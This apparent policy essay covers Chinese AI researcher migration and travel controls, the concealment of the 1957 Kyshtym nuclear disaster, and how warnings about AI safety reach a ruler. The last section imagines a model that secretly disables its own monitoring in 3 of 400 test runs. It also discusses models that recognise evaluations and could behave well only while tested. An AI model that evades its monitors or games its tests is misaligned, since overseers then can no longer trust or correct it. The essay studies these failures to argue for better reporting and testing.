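NeurIPS data probably overstate China's lead, because Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. The Economist also looked at 483 people who contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution.

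Most established Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share that stayed could be from about 79 to 92 percent.

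The few who went back to China have mattered a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that, more recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent.

Returning to China has also become more common. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12 percent had gone back by 2019 and 28 percent by 2025. This is consistent with the finding that 87 of 100 stayed, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already doing research in the United States in 2019, while the newer figure includes recent graduates and people who studied in other countries.

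The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These figures imply that the flow was still at about 55 percent of its 2017 level a year earlier. Stanford HAI still ranks the United States first for AI talent, but the data firm Digital Science counts more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. Nearly half of the Chinese researchers in that count are students, which may explain part of the disagreement.

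### The people behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese laboratory can get with researchers who trained in China. Researchers at the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 people credited on its seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution, and most of them are now in China. The Economist writes that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. Both accounts can be true, since an affiliation may be a job or a research visit that didn't lead to a degree.

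The Hoover study also reports that 70.3 percent of the researchers in its sample who had moved between countries ended up in China, and it concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But everyone in the sample had written a paper for a Chinese company, so it would include few researchers who settled in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang used a much better way to measure departures: they started with people in America and followed them over time.

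### Travel and visa rules

Since early 2026 China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. By September the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. China already restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state companies, according to 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026), a Korean account of the same reporting. Officials had become more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing made Meta undo.

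A Chinese regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 allows ministries to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on exporting technology and may endanger industrial or technological security. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* notes that these bans have no fixed time limit. The lawyers Song and Guan read the regulation narrowly, since it requires a violation and does not let officials stop people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. However, the travel approvals that Bloomberg describes apply to people because of their jobs.

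According to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, expects that only actual cases will show outsiders how broadly China applies the regulation. China's draft export rules for 23 AI technologies could considerably widen the regulation's reach. If they take effect, a researcher who explained a listed method to a foreign colleague might commit the violation needed for the regulation to apply.

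The United States has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and less comfortable for them to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang write that since 2018, students have faced long visa delays and Chinese researchers have faced spying prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but that August President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The same year, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese.

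Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that American limits on educational exchange with China hurt the United States more than China. The talent figures support this for AI research, because American institutions depend far more on Chinese graduates than Chinese institutions depend on foreigners. The figures do not measure how many secrets the limits protect.

### What a closed border costs

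Chinese researchers usually go abroad as students, so controls on established researchers miss most of the people who leave. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious specialists may now have to choose between staying for good and leaving early in their careers. The controls also give students already abroad a new reason not to return.

A rough calculation indicates the size of the possible loss. Of every 1,000 NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree in 2025, 680 worked in China and 320 elsewhere. Suppose all 320 had a graduate degree from abroad, and 28 percent of people with such degrees return. Then about 444 studied abroad, and 124 of them came back. If the return rate fell to its 2019 level of 12 percent, only 53 would come back, and China would have 71 fewer researchers. To offset that loss, the controls would have to keep 71 people who would otherwise have left, more than a tenth of the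 680. It seems unlikely that so many established researchers would leave.

Beijing may still think the controls are worthwhile, because some researchers matter more than others, which a headcount doesn't show. One chief scientist who moves to an American company could take a laboratory's best methods with them, as Zippe did with the centrifuge. The state can also pay people to return. China's Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan, about $100,000, along with research grants and help with housing. These offers would have to outweigh researchers' fear of not being able to leave again.

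A state AGI project would probably cut its staff off from foreign colleagues altogether. The Soviet bomb program managed with this isolation in the 1940s because some of its scientists had studied abroad before the border closed, and because the Americans published the Smyth Report. China would start with far more trained people than Kurchatov had, but it could learn less from reading because the leading American companies now keep most of their methods secret. A closed border would also stop the conversations and hiring through which much of these companies' knowledge spreads.

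Such a project would also struggle to hide its researchers. DeepSeek's papers list hundreds of authors, 31 of whom appear on all seven of the main papers. If those 31 stopped publishing and travelling at the same time, foreign observers could infer that a secret project was under way, as Flerov did in 1942. American companies attract less suspicion when their researchers stop publishing, because the companies have commercial reasons for secrecy.

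A closed Chinese border might hurt American laboratories most, because they would lose one of their main sources of new researchers for as long as people do most of the research. American visa rules already have some of this effect. They also make it harder for the United States to benefit if oppressive Chinese controls make researchers want to leave, as it benefited when Fermi and Szilard arrived.

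## The Kyshtym disaster and how it was concealed

A government that keeps a program secret can hide its accidents as well as its methods. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the plant in the southern Urals that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. According to Martin's *Roy and Zhores Medvedev* (2023), a biography of two Soviet dissidents, only Chernobyl and Fukushima rank higher on the international scale of nuclear accidents. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989. Mayak and its workers' town were secret, so the disaster took its name from the nearby town of Kyshtym.

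### How the tank exploded

Workers at Mayak dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium. This left a liquid full of fission products, radioactive fragments of split atoms that give off heat for years. According to Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*, the plant kept this waste in underground steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres, set in concrete trenches. Water flowing around each tank cooled it, and instruments measured the temperature and the level of the liquid.

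Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes two accounts of how the cooling of tank 14 failed. Russian researchers write that the temperature controls broke down and too little water reached the tank. The writer James Mahaffey says that a pipe broke in 1956 and the engineers turned off the water because digging up the tank would have been a lot of work. In Mahaffey's version, the staff chose to leave the tank without cooling, whereas if the Russian account is right, they may not have known that it was overheating.

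A rough calculation suggests that the cooling had been broken for weeks at least. The tank held 20 million curies, an older unit of radioactivity, so 7.4 × 10^17 atoms decayed every second. If each decay released 1.6 × 10^-13 joules, a typical amount, the waste produced about 120 kilowatts of heat. At that power, boiling away 300 tonnes of water would take about eleven weeks, even if no heat escaped. It would have taken less time if the tank was less full, and the waste also gave off more heat when it was fresher, but working instruments would still have given the staff plenty of warning.

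The water evaporated and left dry salts, mostly nitrates mixed with acetates. The mixture was explosive because nitrates supply oxygen and acetates burn. It exploded at about 350°C, with the force of up to 100 tons of TNT by Mahaffey's estimate, and threw off a 160-ton concrete lid. The explosion was chemical and involved no nuclear chain reaction.

About 90 percent of the radioactivity fell within five kilometres. Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2017) estimate that the other 2 million curies spread beyond the site. The wind carried it northeast, leaving a contaminated strip about 300 kilometres long. Estimates of the strip's area range from about 900 square kilometres, in the first official Soviet account, to 23,000. The low figure covers land contaminated enough to justify evacuation, while the high one includes land only slightly above normal fallout. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym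 1957* (Rabl, 2012) gives 20,000 square kilometres, with 270,000 inhabitants.

### Warnings before the explosion

Mayak's managers already knew that the plant's waste could harm people outside it. Between 1949 and 1956, the plant discharged over 100 petabecquerels (2.7 million curies) of radioactivity into the Techa river, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. That is more than the explosion later spread beyond the site. About 98 percent of the discharge occurred between December 1949 and November 1951, and people downstream developed radiation sickness.

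Part of this problem may have come from copying an American design. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) supposes that Mayak's designers followed Hanford, the American plutonium plant, which returned its cooling water to the Columbia River. The Columbia carries about a thousand times as much water as the Techa, so this disposal method, already risky at Hanford, would have been disastrous at Mayak.

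The managers responded to the Techa disaster by diverting most of the waste to a small lake, Karachay, and later building the underground tanks. This moved the danger rather than removing it. Rabl writes that Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time, and that 17,245 Mayak workers received excessive radiation doses between 1948 and 1958. A plant that overexposed its own staff on this scale was unlikely to stop production to repair a waste tank.

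There may also have been explicit warnings. Medvedev (1976), in *Two decades of dissidence*, says that nuclear scientists had often warned against burying waste near the surface, and that officials rejected sinking it in the deep ocean as too slow and expensive. Medvedev had heard this second-hand and does not say who gave or received the warnings. The Techa is better evidence that the managers had warning of the danger, because they could not have missed the sick villagers.

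### What people near the plant were told

On the evening of the explosion, people in the region saw bluish-violet colours in the sky. The local press suggested that they were polar lights, unusually far south. Within days, officials ordered peasants to slaughter their animals, bury their crops and plough up their fields. The authorities moved more than 11,000 people out of over 20 villages and demolished the houses, without explanation.

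*Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* reports that people evacuated the worst-hit villages within 10 days, but that others stayed for up to 250. Anyone who knew about the Techa could guess that something had gone wrong at Mayak, but they could not tell which wells, fields or food stores to avoid while they waited to leave.

Even when officials warned people, they did not say why. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who later moved to Israel, drove through the area in 1960. Road signs told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and only the chimneys of destroyed houses were left in the villages.

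Doctors were also badly prepared. According to Medvedev, no laboratory in the country could routinely check patients' chromosomes for radiation damage. The Soviet state had suppressed genetics for years in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with powerful political support, and this made the accident's victims harder to treat.

### What the CIA knew

Rumours soon reached the West. In April 1958 a Danish newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident" but connected it with weapons tests. On 23 May the CIA received a report that Soviet visitors to the Brussels world's fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion. According to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, the visitors said the accident was widely known in the Soviet Union and was generally believed to have killed several score people. Another CIA report, quoted by The Black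 Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, said food shops in a nearby city had closed as a precaution against radiation.

The CIA's own papers only partly support Rabl's claim that the agency had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. The CIA's internal memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, from October 1978, calls an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". So the agency knew there had been an accident but, two decades later, still rejected the true cause. The memo also advises against publishing an account, because Americans were arguing about nuclear power and waste and the CIA might be drawn into the dispute. This is good evidence of a political motive in 1978, though in 1958 the agency may simply have been protecting its sources.

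### Medvedev's disclosure

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, revealed the accident almost by chance. In November 1976 he mentioned it in a *New Scientist* article about dissident scientists, believing that Western experts already knew about it. Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "rubbish". When an American physicist telephoned Hanford to check, staff said they would have known if anything like that had happened.

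The sceptics had some reason to doubt Medvedev, who gave the year as 1958, named the wrong town and blamed nuclear reactions in the waste. In a 1979 article in *Science*, William Stratton and colleagues also argued that engineers could calculate exactly how much heat the waste produces and build reliable cooling. They found it hard to believe that such widespread contamination could go almost undiscussed for 20 years.

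American officials also misjudged Soviet practice. In a January 1978 letter to a congressman, included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, the US Department of Energy said it could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. It assumed that the Soviets stored their waste much as the Americans did. The tanks were in fact fairly similar, but the officials had not considered that a plant might fail to maintain its cooling system. They were also responsible for waste tanks of their own, so it suited them to think such an explosion impossible.

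### The evidence in Soviet ecology papers

To prove the story, Medvedev turned to published Soviet research on how radioactivity spreads through nature. According to Patterson's (1979) review of Medvedev's book, a professor had invited Medvedev in 1958 to join a secret research station in the contaminated zone. He refused because he would not have been able to publish. But he knew who had gone, and in the late 1960s their names reappeared on papers about land and lakes that had supposedly been contaminated as experiments.

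The experiments were far too large for the contamination to have been deliberate. Stanley Auerbach of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, explained why to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 1979. According to the transcript, NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, his team had found at least 115 relevant papers. One reported on 21 contaminated deer, which would need a large area to live in, and others described contaminated lakes of up to about 20 square kilometres. None gave an exact location, but only the Chelyabinsk region, where Mayak is, had the right combination of trees, animals and soils.

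The mix of isotopes suggested that the contamination came from nuclear waste. Fission produces roughly equal radioactivity from strontium-90 and caesium-137, but the papers reported over a hundred times as much from strontium. A reactor accident or a bomb would have released both, so Auerbach inferred that someone had removed the caesium first, perhaps to make radiation sources for preserving food. The large amount of cerium-144, which decays quickly, suggested that the waste was one or two years old. Akleyev and colleagues later confirmed that the plant had extracted caesium and that the waste was about a year old.

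In July 1980, *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, by Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, supported Medvedev's main claim that an accident had released nuclear waste over a large area. But Medvedev had also estimated that one lake contained a billion curies of strontium, which Auerbach thought was at least a thousand times too high.

Scientists at Los Alamos still disagreed. When Medvedev spoke there in 1978, Edward Teller accused him of fearmongering. Soran and Stillman of the laboratory blamed years of pollution in the Techa, acid rain and general carelessness. They also suggested that wind might have blown radioactive dust from a dried-out waste pond. They were wrong about 1957, but something very similar had happened in April 1967, when wind spread sediment from the shores of Lake Karachay over 1,800 square kilometres.

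### What the Soviet Union learned in secret

The Soviet government finally acknowledged the explosion in June 1989, during a local debate about building a nuclear power station. Boris Nikipelov, a deputy minister, said that 2 million curies had escaped and that there had been no casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The state news agency compared this with 50 million curies from Chernobyl but left out the 18 million that had fallen on Mayak's own site.

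Neither Nikipelov's claim nor Medvedev's original estimate of hundreds of deaths looks reliable. Akleyev and colleagues attribute 27 of 1,426 later cancer cases in the exposed population to the accident. No one could detect such a small excess without records of who had lived where and for how long, which the authorities had collected in secret.

The secret station also produced useful science. Its researchers followed strontium through soil, plants and animals and worked on making the land usable again. According to the official account, economic activity had resumed in 80 percent of the contaminated zone by 1978. Medvedev says the accident shocked nuclear physicists into pressing harder for genetics, which the government then legalized for medicine and radiation research.

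The Soviet system seems to have learned more about coping with contamination than about preventing it. Lake Karachay was still an open waste store ten years after the explosion. Secrecy probably contributed, because few people outside the nuclear ministry knew enough to question the practice.

Foreign engineers could read the ecological results but could not learn what had caused the contamination. At a 1971 conference in Geneva, Soviet scientists presented some of this work in a session that Hill chaired, and nobody asked a question. Foreign engineers therefore missed the lesson that nitrate waste mixed with organic chemicals can explode if it dries out and gets hot. This mattered at Hanford because it also had nitrate waste in underground tanks. In 1990, after the Soviet admission, the US Congress finally ordered the Department of Energy to identify the Hanford tanks that might release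 waste because of rising temperature or pressure.

### Concealment at Hanford and Windscale

Democratic governments hid nuclear releases too. In December 1949, Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine without warning the people living downwind. The US Air Force wanted to use the experiment, known as the Green Run, to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Hanford usually let fuel cool for about three months before dissolving it, so that most of the iodine-131, which halves every eight days, would decay. For the Green Run, it waited only 16 days, which left roughly 600 times as much iodine-131 in the fuel.

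Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013), a history of the towns built for workers at Hanford and Mayak, estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies over four decades. Brown argues that residents of both towns accepted secrecy and risk in return for good housing, schools and pay. On this view, a government can sometimes keep an accident quiet without secret police.

The British government was more open about Windscale, where a plutonium reactor caught fire less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion. The public heard about the fire almost at once, and within days the authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led an inquiry and finished its report that month. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a summary, partly because he feared the full report would endanger nuclear cooperation with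 the United States.

| | Green Run | Kyshtym | Windscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 1949 | September 1957 | October 1957 |
| Cause | deliberate test | waste explosion | reactor fire |
| Told to people nearby | nothing | orders without a reason | news of the fire, milk ban |
| Official disclosure | 1986 | 1989 | 1988, full report |
| Delay | 36 years | nearly 32 years | 30 years |

The American government therefore kept the Green Run secret for longer than the Soviet government denied Kyshtym. But the Green Run was a much smaller secret, since it left no ruined villages. An American government that demolished more than 20 villages without giving a reason would have faced lawsuits and reporters within weeks. The British milk ban is a better comparison for how a government treats people it knows are in danger, and it differed greatly from the Soviet response.

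### How the truth came out

The Green Run became public because local journalists and people living near Hanford demanded the plant's records, and the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages in 1986. Penney's report came out under a British rule that opened most government papers after 30 years. Neither disclosure required a change of political system. Soviet citizens had no comparable way to force their government to open its files, and it acknowledged Kyshtym only after Chernobyl and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

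Medvedev was treated more harshly in the Soviet Union than in the West. The Soviet authorities locked him in a psychiatric hospital in 1970 for his writings, and stripped him of his citizenship in 1973 while he was in London. His story was not welcomed in the West either. British intelligence questioned him for two days in 1977, and his American publisher decided to send the manuscript to Hill to check that it did not slander him. The publisher went ahead only after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

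Still, Medvedev's opponents could not stop others from checking the story. Within about a year of the *New Scientist* article, a citizens' group had used the Freedom of Information Act to get 14 CIA documents, though the agency withheld 15 more. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, both government laboratories, then contradicted each other in public, while Soviet scientists who knew what had happened could not join the argument.

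Monitoring has since made large releases harder to hide. The 1957 plume fell mostly inside the Soviet Union, but in 2017 stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* reports that scientists used weather models to trace it to the southern Urals, and that Russian authorities repeatedly denied Mayak's involvement. Foreign scientists could still identify the likely source because they had a cloud to measure, but an accident inside an AI laboratory would not produce one.

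## How bad news about AI safety reaches a ruler

A government can hide a nuclear accident like the one at Mayak, but the accident still leaves sick people and contaminated land. The first sign that an AI model is unsafe, however, may be a few lines in one researcher's notes. Whether anyone acts on them depends on the people who report the finding, and in a state AGI project the ruler can punish those people.

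### From the researcher to the ruler

Suppose a researcher in a state AGI project gives a new model the same realistic task 400 times. In three of the runs, the model secretly switches off the software that monitors it. To reach the ruler, the finding has to be passed on five times, from the researcher to a team leader, then to the head of the laboratory, a ministry, the official who runs the whole project, and finally the ruler.

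The researcher with the best evidence of a safety problem is also the least protected. Three failures in 400 test runs could come from a fault in the test, and a false alarm about the ruler's favourite project might look like sabotage, so it is safer to run more tests and say nothing for now. A researcher at an American company risks a bonus, shares or a job rather than prison, and can usually find work at a competitor. Even this much smaller risk can keep someone quiet about an uncertain result.

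The team leader has a deadline and can soften the finding without lying. "Rare anomalies, under investigation" is true, but it leaves out the number and what the model did. An American team leader faces much the same temptation when the company wants to release a model before a competitor.

The head of the laboratory has promised results to the state, and rival institutes want the budget. In an American company, the chief executive has made promises to investors, and internal safety bodies often cannot overrule executives. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine AI companies, criticizes OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

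Ministry officials may not understand the finding. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, in both China and the United States the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. A Chinese official who cannot judge a technical warning can still see that it threatens the AI Plus targets. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order began to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, but companies take part voluntarily, so some bad news may never reach the government.

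The official who runs the project has the most to lose by giving the ruler bad news. Beria did give Stalin some. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet Kurchatov's dates. But Beria could hardly have hidden the lack of a bomb, whereas an official can hide a model's flaw for as long as the model seems to work. The chief executive of an American AI company doesn't report to the president in this way, and the company's employees can take a warning to Congress or the press.

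Reports can become far more optimistic on the way up even in a democracy. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission on the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000.

People in a coercive state often denounce each other, so a ruler may find it hard to tell a real warning from an attack on a rival. At a banquet in the late 1940s, a secret policeman told Khariton, "if only you knew how many letters I get about you", and added that he didn't believe any of them. Khariton was an easy target because he was Jewish, had studied in Cambridge and had a mother in Jerusalem. When Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to complain about Beria, he added a postscript saying that the letter was not a denunciation and asking Stalin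 to show it to Beria.

### What silence tells the ruler

A ruler who hears of no problems needs to know how likely it is that there are none. Let p be the probability that a model has a serious flaw, before any report, and r the probability that a report of an existing flaw reaches the ruler. If nobody reports flaws that don't exist, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flaw when the ruler has heard nothing:

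P(flaw | no report) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose the model has a flaw with probability p, and the ruler hears of a flaw, if there is one, with probability r. The chance that the model has a flaw and the ruler does not hear of it is p(1 − r), and the chance that there is no flaw to report is 1 − p. If the ruler hears of no flaw, the chance that the model has one anyway is p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]. For p = 0.2 and r = 0.9, this is 0.02/0.82, or about 2 percent. For the same p and r = 0.3, it is 0.14/0.94, or about 15 percent.

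| Chance that a flaw is reported (r) | Chance of a flaw after silence, p = 0.2 | Chance of a flaw after silence, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 41% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% |

If subordinates never report flaws (r = 0), their silence carries no information, and the ruler should be as worried as before. The greater danger is that the ruler misjudges r. A ruler who believes that subordinates report 90 percent of flaws, when they report only 30 percent, underestimates the risk about sixfold.

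The probability r that the ruler learns of a flaw can be low even when each handover is likely to succeed. If the researcher always finds the flaw and each of the five handovers succeeds with probability 0.8, r is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. For r to reach 0.9, each handover must succeed about 98 percent of the time. Real handovers are not independent, because everyone in a frightened organization fears the same thing, but the calculation shows why a long chain of fairly honest people can still fail to get the report to the ruler.

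A second route to the ruler helps a great deal. If r is 0.3 and an independent route, such as a newspaper or a trusted scientist, has a 50 percent chance of carrying the same news, the chance that the news arrives by at least one route is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The probability that there is a flaw when the ruler has heard nothing then falls from 15 percent to 8 percent. China has something like this second route. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions of AI safety, gives a platform to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Such people could take a warning past several layers of officials, but only if they heard of it, and a secret project would probably keep it from them.

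### Beria's demands for proof

Beria dealt with this problem by asking to see things for himself. In December 1946 he watched Kurchatov's team start the first Soviet reactor, but there was little to see. According to Holloway, he asked, "Is that it?" and wanted to know how he could be sure the reactor was running.

At the plutonium works, the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov showed Beria a piece of the metal. Beria asked how he could know it was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel that it was warm, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it. Alexandrov suggested that he stay all night and see that it did not cool down, but Beria walked off. The test was a good one because plutonium gives off about two watts per kilogram as its atoms decay, and will do so for thousands of years. A man who knew no physics could have checked the claim by touching the metal again in the morning.

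In 1946 the Soviet Union sent two observers to the American atomic tests in the Pacific, one of them the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov. Three years later, he watched the first Soviet test from a few kilometres away. Beria drove over soon after the explosion to ask him whether it had looked like the American ones. Holloway remarks that nobody who trusts his scientists would ask this.

The scientists knew how much depended on the test. They later told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case it failed, and that after it succeeded he crossed out "execution" and wrote "Hero of Socialist Labour". Holloway doubts that the list existed. Beria protected his scientists, including the Jewish ones, while they were useful.

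Fear did less damage to the Soviet bomb project than one might expect. A scientist who lied about progress could fool Beria for some months, but not after a test in which the bomb failed to explode. The test would show everyone at once whether the bomb worked, including Beria, who understood little physics and suspected his scientists as he had suspected his spies.

### Why no test settles that an AI is safe

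A single test can prove that a bomb explodes, but proving that a model is safe requires showing that it will not do serious harm in any situation it will meet. There are far too many situations to test them all.

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that performs 100 million tasks a day would fail 30,000 times a day. That may be tolerable for ordinary mistakes, but it would not be for a model switching off its own monitoring.

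Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model cannot tell the difference. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The results show that models had the information to behave differently in tests, not that they did so. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them and differently afterwards, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

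Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar weakness. If a model fails to design a weapon, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used one model widely before outside testers finished testing it.

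A ruler like Beria would also find it hard to check a warning. If the model in the earlier example switches off its monitoring in 3 of 400 runs, ten demonstrations for the ruler's deputy would have only a 7 percent chance of showing this even once. If none did, the researcher would look like a fool or a saboteur. A log of the three bad runs would help, but the deputy would have to trust the people who kept it.

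Poor tests also reduce the advantage of an honest organization. If the chance of a flaw before testing is 20 percent (p = 0.2), the tests find every flaw, and each of the five handovers succeeds 98 percent of the time, a ruler who hears of no flaw still faces a 2 percent chance that one exists. If each handover succeeds only 80 percent of the time, that chance is 14 percent. With tests that find only half of all flaws, the figures are 12 and 17 percent. The ruler of the honest organization is still better informed, but by much less, because people can't report flaws they haven't found. Better tests would therefore benefit honest organizations most.

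### Evidence of suppression

Soviet engineers and officials failed to pass on bad news both before and after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. In 1983 engineers starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania noticed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers informed other plants and promised changes, but had not made them by 1986, and Chernobyl's operating instructions did not explain the danger. After the explosion, the plant's director reported radiation of 3.6 roentgens an hour, the highest reading the available instruments could show. A civil defence officer measured far more, but the director did not believe him. The authorities began to evacuate the nearest town about 36 hours after the explosion.

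After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China tried to prevent such failures in disease reporting by building an online system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. But when patients with a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials instead of using the system as intended, so Beijing learned of the outbreak late. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. By 14 January, national health officials were calling the situation severe in a closed meeting, but they did not tell the public that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

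Disasters are a biased sample, because histories rarely cover the warnings that got through. Studies of official data are more systematic. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with the growth of their lights at night, measured by satellite. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, overstating it by an estimated 35 percent. An autocracy that reported 5 percent growth would have grown by about 3.7 percent. This does not prove that the rulers were deceived, since they may have ordered the false figures themselves.

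Local officials in China, whose careers depended partly on clean air, used to have some control over the pollution readings they sent to the central government. Beijing then installed monitors that sent the data automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) found that reported levels of coarse dust rose by 35 percent immediately after automation. Since the air had not suddenly become dirtier, officials had probably been understating the pollution.

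The same study shows that a coercive state can repair a reporting system when it wants to, but the repair worked because a machine can measure dust without human judgment. A ministry could similarly require laboratories to send it complete records of every training run and test. That would make the three bad runs harder to delete, but someone in the ministry would still have to notice and understand them.

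### Chinese and Western practice in 2025 and 2026

American AI companies disclose considerably more about safety than Chinese ones, but the division is not simply between democracies and China. The French company Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

| Company | Overall grade | Published safety framework | Whistleblower policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | yes | 5.7 |
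| OpenAI | C | yes | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | yes | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | yes | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D− | no | 0.0 |
| Alibaba | D− | no | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | yes | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | no | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | no | 0.5 |

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the third version of Google DeepMind's framework. The low whistleblower scores partly reflect missing information, because the institute gave zero wherever it found nothing, and Z.ai skipped those survey questions. A company may have unpublished internal rules, but its employees would be less able to rely on them in a dispute.

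China's nearest equivalents come from state bodies and industry groups. China Daily reports that seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, however, DeepSeek was missing from the second round, and none of the Chinese companies that signed international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab did publish a framework and test results with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization.

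Some bad news about AI safety appears in public in China. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in hacking. But CAICT invites companies to register for its safety evaluations, as *ChinAI #351* describes, so a company with a worrying model could decline to register.

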